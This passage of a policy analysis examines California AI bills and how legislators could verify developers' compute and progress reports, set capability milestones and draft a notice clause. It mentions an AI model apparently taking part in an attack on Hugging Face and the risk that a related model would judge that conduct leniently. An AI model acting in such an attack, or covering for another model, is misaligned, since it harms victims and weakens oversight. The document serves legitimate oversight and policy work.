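SB 27 would also let each developer choose how to count its computing operations, and verifying the reports can't fix that. Suppose a company performs 600 units of operations for research and 400 for serving customers. Research then accounts for 60% of its operations.

Now suppose the research jobs use 8-bit numbers and the customer service uses 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. The company decides to count an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. Research becomes 300 units and customer service remains 400, so research's share is 300 ÷ 700, or about 43%, even though the company is running the same jobs on the same chips.

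The second method is defensible because many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so the research may occupy only 43% of the company's chip time. An auditor who checked whether the company had applied its stated method correctly would approve either figure.

If the state capped research at 50%, the weights set in a footnote about numerical precision would determine how much research the company could do. With equal weights, it would have to cut research from 600 units to 400, assuming that customer service stayed the same. It could expand research to 800 units with half weights.

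Lifland and colleagues add that a developer can choose which chips to assign to which work. It could run research on the hardware that its counting method weights least. A fixed counting rule would remove most of this freedom. Until the state has one, developers could report their chip-hours for each use, broken down by type of chip and numerical precision. An analyst could then recalculate every company's share by the same method, and a verifier could check the reported chip-hours.

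### Employees

Engineers who run research jobs under the label "customer service" can reveal the mislabeling, which outsiders can't see from the totals. Employees can also reveal that the company left its best model out of a report. They are less likely to notice an error in company-wide figures, because few of them see all the data.

SB 53 protects only certain staff who report certain risks, and its remedies are modest. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog, explains that whistleblowers can sue or bring an administrative action, but relief is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. A court could order a company to stop retaliating, but the provisions don't include damages for a whistleblower whose career has suffered. Many employees also own shares in the company and would lose money if a disclosure hurt it.

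AB 1 would strengthen these protections, according to Bauer-Kahan. A reporting law could provide some of that added protection by making false progress reports illegal, because California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. An engineer outside the safety team could then report false compute figures without having to argue that they posed a catastrophic risk.

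### Penalties

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban would not clearly cover a false figure for research computing or time saved by AI, so a law requiring progress reports needs its own rule on false statements. It probably needs the same exception too, since developers will make honest mistakes with new measures.

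The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company that rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour spends that much every five hours. SB 27's daily fines, which could rise with global revenue, would be harder to ignore, but only the Attorney General could seek them, and would have to do so in court. The bill has no criminal penalties, which Lifland and colleagues count among its weaknesses. Federal law requires the chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and knowingly false certification is a crime. A state could at least require a named officer to sign each progress report, which would give that officer a personal reason to check where the numbers came from.

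The effect of a penalty depends on how likely the other checks are to expose a false report. If each quarterly audit independently has a one-in-four chance of exposing a false category, the falsehood has a 32% chance of going undetected for a year and a 10% chance of going undetected for two. Even a mediocre audit can deter lying if auditors repeat it and the fine is large. The law could also encourage honesty by waiving the fine for a company that corrects an error before anyone else finds it.

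### Chips and electricity

A legislature can also compare a developer's reports with evidence that the developer doesn't control. AI chips use a lot of electricity, and researchers can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images, planning documents and utility records. Epoch AI publishes such estimates for the largest sites.

Suppose a data centre supplies 150 megawatts to its computers, and each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. The site can power about 100,000 chips. If the developer's report implies only 60,000, an official should ask about the rest, because the site could power about 80,000 even if the estimate is 20% too high. The missing chips may be idle, not yet installed or rented to another company, but the developer should be able to prove it with contracts or records. If the report implied 90,000 chips, asking would not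 be useful, because the estimate is too rough to show that a gap that small is real.

Outside data can help the state detect a large omission, but the state can learn almost nothing from them about what the chips were doing. A chip may use about as much power training the next model as answering customers' questions. The method also works poorly for developers that rent computing from several cloud companies. The state could ask for these developers' invoices, which would at least confirm the total.

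### Who would do the work, and who would pay

*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) describes evaluators as a new profession whose members often work on behalf of the companies they examine. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators, including a former OpenAI whistleblower, signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. Even independent evaluators would find general-purpose systems hard to audit, because nobody can test every use.

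METR's assessment gives a rough idea of the staff required. It studied mainly one question at one company, and took the equivalent of about 2.5 people working for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Doing the same every quarter at five companies would take 550 person-weeks a year, or about 12 people working 46 weeks each. If each person cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $6 million, or $1.2 million per company. The cost per company is about 0.1% of the research spending that brings a company under SB 27. That is manageable, but it may be hard to find 12 suitable people, since the developers want to hire them too. Since working on the "trust but verify" report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one writer has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

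AB 1405 tries to limit the resulting conflicts. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would likely impair their independence. An earlier version also barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The summary of the enacted bill mentions only the period of the audit, so an auditor could still hope for a job offer soon after it ends. Restoring the 12-month rule would make auditors less tempted to go easy on a company they hope to join, but it might also discourage good candidates from becoming auditors.

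Payment raises a similar problem. SB 813 lets verifiers charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a verifier still wants the company to hire it again next year. The state could collect fees from developers and choose the verifiers itself, so that a verifier wouldn't lose a client by writing a critical report.

Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for computing. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR analyzed the incident with a model from the same family as one that took part in it. Such a model might overlook a related model's conduct or judge it too leniently. Using a rival company's model would avoid that problem but could send OpenAI's confidential logs to a competitor.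 An evaluator could instead run a model with published weights on its own machines, if a good enough model exists. SB 53 calls for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that might supply the computing power, but only if the legislature funds it.

### Secrecy

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. An evaluator who visits several companies learns each one's research methods and may later work for one of them. Each additional account on a company's systems also gives hackers another way in. SB 813 may add to the concern about research methods reaching competitors, because its working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies.

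Most of these dangers are manageable. Evaluators can read sensitive records on the developer's own computers and take away only their notes, after a security check. They can ask staff to run a test in front of them instead of controlling the model directly. The working groups can discuss how to classify jobs without seeing anyone's logs. Companies already share secrets with employees, lawyers and financial auditors under similar rules. Anthropic also let METR examine unpublished data for eleven weeks.

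Some risk would remain, and it would grow with the amount of detail evaluators see. A state can limit this risk by giving evaluators only the access they need to check each claim. To confirm that research used 60% of a company's computing, an evaluator may need to see only the length, owner and purpose of a sample of jobs. Explaining why research sped up could require the company to reveal its most valuable ideas, so a legislature should ask for those less often and let fewer people read them.

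## Setting milestones that trigger action

A committee that receives new figures every quarter still has to decide which figure would make it act. When it sets a milestone, it chooses that level in advance, along with the action required when a developer reaches it. For example, a model's time horizon is an indicator, and a quarterly report might list the best model's as 90 hours. The state could turn this indicator into a milestone by requiring a developer to notify it within 15 days once its model passes 167 hours, or one month of skilled work.

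AI companies already set themselves milestones that trigger action. In 2024, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* paired abilities that would call for stronger protection ("Capability Thresholds") with the protection itself ("Required Safeguards"). *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an account of the policy's third version, describes these as "conditional, or if-then, commitments".

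SB 53 requires large developers to define capability thresholds but has no clear rule for what must happen when a model crosses one. An earlier version of the bill came closer to setting such a rule. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the 2025 amendments in that version would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their thresholds and to document their response.

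### How growth and error blur the date

Suppose time horizons double every four months, somewhat slower than METR's recent estimate of 89 days. Over any period, they grow by a factor of:

growth = 2^(months ÷ 4)

The table adds one month for a developer to prepare each report.

| Reports arrive every | Growth between reports | Longest wait from crossing to report | Horizon by then, compared with the milestone |
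|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8 times | 13 months | 9.5 times |
| Quarter | 1.7 times | 4 months | 2 times |
| Month | 1.2 times | 2 months | 1.4 times |

If reports are annual, a legislature that asked to know when a model reached a one-month horizon might not find out until the best model could do tasks that take a person more than nine months.

Measurement error also makes the date uncertain:

uncertainty in the date = doubling time × log₂(top of the range ÷ bottom of the range)

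If the time horizon doubles every four months, a range spanning a factor of four leaves the date of crossing a milestone uncertain by eight months. For example, if the central estimate reaches 167 hours on 1 January 2028 but the true horizon could be half or double that, the model may have crossed the milestone in September 2027, or developers may not cross it until May 2028. Real ranges can be wider. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, would leave the date uncertain by more than 14 months at this rate. More frequent reports bring the estimate to legislators sooner but don't narrow the range.

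A drafter can allow for both problems by working backwards. Suppose legislators want a response in place before AI can do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The report may arrive up to four months after AI crosses the milestone, and legislators need another six months to hold a hearing and act. The time horizon doubles 2.5 times in those ten months, so the milestone has to be 2,000 hours divided by 5.7, or about 350 hours. If the true horizon could be twice the reported one, the drafter should halve the milestone to about 175 hours, close to one month of work.

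The answer depends heavily on the pace of progress. If horizons doubled every three months, the same calculation would give about 100 hours. An agency therefore needs to be able to lower a milestone as progress speeds up. It should have to make the change before any developer gets close to the milestone, perhaps while the best model is still at least one doubling below it. Otherwise a company could lobby to move the milestone just as its model was about to cross it.

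### Observed and forecast crossings

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress, roughly by doubling its rate. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects this speed-up. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

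In METR's assessment, published five days earlier, progress had doubled but would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. A company with those figures could be over the threshold if the test is whether progress has doubled, but under it if the test is whether AI has doubled progress.

Anthropic issued version 3.1 of the policy on 2 April 2026, five weeks after version 3, partly because readers had found the language about AI doubling the rate of progress unclear. The company said the new definition did not significantly change the policy's substance. But it still had to clarify its own threshold within weeks, and a legislature should expect to do the same.

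An observed milestone gives firmer evidence than a forecast one because an evaluator can repeat the test, but it arrives late, which matters most when progress is accelerating. A forecast milestone gives officials time to prepare, but it may not be reached when expected, or at all. Developers also control much of the evidence behind a forecast. A company selling shares may want to predict rapid progress, while a company facing a limit on its research has reason to predict slow progress.

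A state can avoid asking for a prediction by making a simple one itself. If the best model has a horizon of 60 hours and horizons double every four months, the time left before 167 hours is:

4 × log₂(167 ÷ 60) ≈ 5.9 months

A rule triggered when a crossing is expected within six months would only just apply. If the doubling time were six months, the wait would be almost nine months and the rule would not apply. The calculation is crude, and it would miss a sudden advance that the developer could foresee. But it relies only on test results, so companies don't have to give opinions, a requirement they could challenge as compelled speech. Developers' forecasts are still useful, especially those they already use to plan their next models.

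### False alarms and late ones

An agency can act when the top of the error range, the central estimate, or the bottom of the range reaches the milestone. If the range spans a factor of four, the top reaches the milestone eight months before the bottom. Acting earlier produces more false alarms, but waiting for near-certainty means that the agency will respond late to most real crossings.

The better choice depends on what follows. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed, F the harm from acting when it hasn't, and L the harm from failing to act when it has. Acting is worthwhile when the expected harm of waiting, p × L, is greater than the expected harm of acting, (1 − p) × F. This gives:

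p > F ÷ (F + L)

If a needless round of outside tests does one-ninth as much harm as missing a real crossing, the agency should order the tests once the probability passes 10%. If a needless limit on research does as much harm as failing to impose a necessary one, the agency should wait until the probability passes 50% to impose it. The formula doesn't determine how large those harms are, which is what people disagree about most. Someone who thinks uncontrolled self-improvement could kill millions of people would accept many more false alarms than someone who mainly expects delayed medicines and lost business.

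Frequent reports create more chances for error. If each monthly report has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a milestone has been crossed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Requiring two consecutive reports of a crossing before acting reduces this to about 3% if the errors are independent, but delays action by a month. Errors often aren't independent. A test that is too easy this month will probably be too easy next month, so the second result should come from a different test or tester where possible.

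### What could follow a crossing

The consequences can range from a letter to a limit on research. The table gives a rough view of the evidence each one needs.

| Consequence | Main cost if the alarm is false | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the state | A few hours of staff time | A forecast, or the top of the range |
| Legislative hearing | Public time and attention | A forecast with published reasons |
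| More frequent reports | Extra work for the developer | The central estimate |
| Outside tests | Weeks of work and some exposure of secrets | The central estimate |
| Limits on research or use | Delayed products and research | A crossing that an outsider has confirmed |

A notice alone may achieve little, because an agency can file it and do nothing. A hearing makes inaction harder, since legislators can question executives in public. More frequent reports shorten the wait for new information when delay matters most.

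Outside tests are often the best next step because they can reduce the uncertainty. If new tests narrow the range from a factor of four to a factor of two, the uncertainty in the date falls from eight months to four, and officials have a better basis for deciding on limits. Microsoft has also endorsed a gradual approach, calling for "graduated safeguards" on autonomous AI research in a recent white paper, Newsweek reports.

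### The limits in SB 27

SB 27 would start two limits on a fixed date, 1 April 2027, whatever the indicators showed. Lifland and colleagues describe them:

- **Research compute cap.** A very large frontier developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing for frontier AI research and development. The bill leaves the percentage blank.
- **Waiting period.** After a frontier model's weights last changed, the developer would have to wait before using it to automate frontier AI research, or using its output to materially improve how frontier models are designed or trained. Meanwhile, it could keep training and evaluating the model, offer it to customers, and run it for safety and security. The bill leaves the length of the wait blank.

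Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to slow progress immediately and the waiting period to matter more once AI does most of the research. A simple calculation supports them. If a company uses 60% of its computing for research and the cap is 50%, it has to cut research computing by a sixth. But if its total computing doubles every year and it can use the other half productively, research computing returns to its old level in about three months. It would then keep growing, though it would remain smaller than it would have been without the cap.

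The waiting period instead limits how often a company can use one model to build the next. Without a wait, a company that takes three months to build each model completes four generations a year. With a six-month wait, each cycle takes nine months, so it completes about 1.3. If automation cut the building time to one week, the company could complete 52 generations a year without the wait but only about two with it. The limit doesn't hold if the company can do the same research with a smaller, exempt model, which is the bill's largest loophole.

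The waiting period could also discourage developers from fixing dangerous flaws. It runs from the last change to the weights, so a developer that retrained a model to remove such a flaw might have to start waiting again. The bill could exempt safety changes, but companies would then have a reason to call other changes safety fixes. Lifland and colleagues like the definition overall but find it somewhat vague. The Attorney General will need examples of what "materially improve" means to enforce it.

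The blanks matter more than almost anything else in the bill. A 90% cap and a one-week wait might change nothing, while a 10% cap and a one-year wait could transform the industry. Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that the bill could gain a year or so, but they worry that the final figures will be too weak. The limits may also come too late, since they are due to start only one month before May 2027, the earliest median forecast in their group for an AI that surpasses human researchers.

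After that, OES would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter, according to Focal News. From July 2027 it could also slow AI progress in other ways and require that a minimum share of computing go to safety. Mowshowitz thinks these powers could include speed limits and even absolute limits on capability.

OES could impose new limits only under certain conditions. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that it could intervene if AI was advancing at a pace that might threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Data Governance Signal adds that OES would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options. These findings would work like a milestone without a number, so OES could respond to dangers nobody predicted, but neither developers nor legislators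 could tell in advance what evidence would be enough. OES could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a few indicator levels that would trigger a review, without promising what it would decide.

SB 11 would go further. Mowshowitz describes it as "an outright moratorium". It appears to be State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, which The San Francisco Focal says would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement technology. A pause imposed directly by law doesn't need a milestone to start, but it needs a way to end. A fixed end date is simple, though the danger may be no smaller by then. A pause that ends when developers demonstrate adequate control would fit its purpose better, but "adequate control" is at least as hard to define as dangerous capability.

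### Automatic consequences or official decisions

Automatic consequences avoid the delay of debating whether to respond. If horizons double every four months, they would grow 2.8-fold during a six-month debate. An automatic rule also spares officials from having to confront a powerful local industry just as it announces its most impressive product.

Competition is another argument for automatic rules. White quotes Steven Adler as saying that companies "face so much pressure to stomp on the gas". Anthropic's plans fit his account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company would accept evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. An automatic rule could assure the company that its rivals would slow down too, as long as the rule applied to every large developer once any of them reached the milestone. If it restrained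 only the company that reached the milestone, rivals could use the time to catch up.

One reason to leave the decision to officials is that measures of AI progress can shift or disagree. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same, and an automatic rule could have imposed a limit because of that change. OpenAI's loss figures show a roughly sevenfold acceleration that Epoch AI's index does not, so a rule tied to the loss figures would have taken effect while a rule tied to the index would not. Officials can ask why the two disagree and consider whether a less burdensome step would be enough.

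Discretion is especially useful in emergencies. AB 1 would let OES order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, and the Governor of California recommended a similar power in November. Nobody can list every event that might justify such an order. But an agency can also use its discretion to avoid a difficult decision, and OES may lack the staff or evidence to decide quickly.

Serious consequences also give developers a reason to distort the measure. A developer that expects a high score to trigger limits on its research can prepare the model poorly for the test, postpone the test, or argue about which tasks should count. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The incentive could be very strong for Anthropic, or any company with similar ambitions, because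 a limit on that work would threaten its business plan.

Developers might distort the figures in every report, which could harm the legislature more than a missed milestone. Legislators would then lose a reliable view of progress even in years when no developer crossed a milestone. The risk is smaller if outside evaluators run the tests that trigger limits, and if a milestone counts as crossed only when at least two indicators show it.

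The best arrangement is probably to make the less burdensome consequences automatic and have officials decide on limits by a deadline. Crossing a milestone would trigger a notice, monthly reports and outside tests. OES would then have 30 days after receiving the test results to impose a limit or publicly explain why it had not. A legislature more worried about delay could instead have a temporary limit begin on day 31 unless OES found it unnecessary.

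### A notice clause and three test cases

Even the mildest consequence, a notice, is hard to draft well. A first attempt might read:

> A large frontier developer shall notify the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days after it releases a frontier model with a time horizon above 167 hours. The Office shall inform the Legislature within 10 days after receiving a notice.

The definitions would have to specify the success rate, the kind of skilled worker, and a test method that OES publishes. OES would also need much longer tasks than METR had in May 2026, when METR's measurements were unreliable above 16 hours.

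**A highly capable model below the compute threshold.** If a large frontier developer releases a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and has a time horizon of 200 hours, the developer does not have to give notice, because the model is below SB 53's compute threshold. Changing "frontier model" to "foundation model" would bring the model under the clause. The clause would still not cover a startup with an equally capable model, so "large frontier developer" should also become "developer".

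That change creates a new problem. A university laboratory might have to run weeks of tests just to learn that it owes nothing. The duty should therefore begin when a developer learns of the result. A large company could then avoid the duty by not testing, so large companies need a separate duty to test:

> A developer shall notify the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days after learning that a foundation model it has released has a time horizon above 167 hours. A large frontier developer shall test its most capable released model every quarter. The Office shall inform the Legislature within 10 days after receiving a notice.

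**A model used only inside the company.** A developer starts using a new model for its own research on 1 February and releases it on 1 August. The developer's tests in February show a horizon of 180 hours, but the clause covers only released models, so the notice isn't due until mid-August. The clause should cover models that a developer "uses or has released", and developers should test a new model before relying on it for research.

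The company might object to revealing an unreleased model. But the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the formal name of SB 53, already makes large developers send OES summaries about internal use. A notice could go to OES in the same way, and OES could tell the legislature about the crossing without naming the company or the model:

> A developer shall notify the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days after learning that the time horizon of a foundation model it uses or has released exceeds 167 hours. A large frontier developer shall test its most capable model, released or not, every quarter and before relying on a new model for AI research. The Office shall inform the Legislature within 10 days after receiving a notice, without identifying an unreleased model or its developer.

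Suppose that in March a company's best model has a horizon of 100 hours, and the company's planning documents predict that a model due in June will reach 200 hours, which would pass the milestone. The company has no obligation yet, because no existing model has passed it. Anthropic was in a similar position in November, when it relied on what it expected from future models.

The clause can cover forecasts that the company has already written down, which is easier to defend in court than making it produce a new one. Some companies might respond by writing fewer forecasts. OES therefore needs the quarterly test results as well. From a horizon of 100 hours and a four-month doubling time, it could calculate for itself that a crossing was about three months away. The repaired clause is longer, but still short for a statute:

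> (a) A developer shall notify the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days after learning that a foundation model it uses or has released has a time horizon above 167 hours, or after forecasting in writing that one of its models will have such a horizon within six months. The notice shall state whether the developer observed or forecast the crossing. (b) A large frontier developer shall test its most capable model, released or not, every quarter and before relying on a new model for AI research, and shall send the results to the Office. (c) The Office shall inform the Legislature within 10 days after receiving a notice, or after concluding from the test results that a crossing is likely within six months. It shall not identify an unreleased model or its developer.

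A developer that forecasts that it will cross a milestone and is wrong should face no penalty, or companies will wait to report until they are certain. The clause also has the same gap as SB 53's revenue test, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales would not have to test its models. OES could test the models that laboratory released, but not any that the laboratory kept private.
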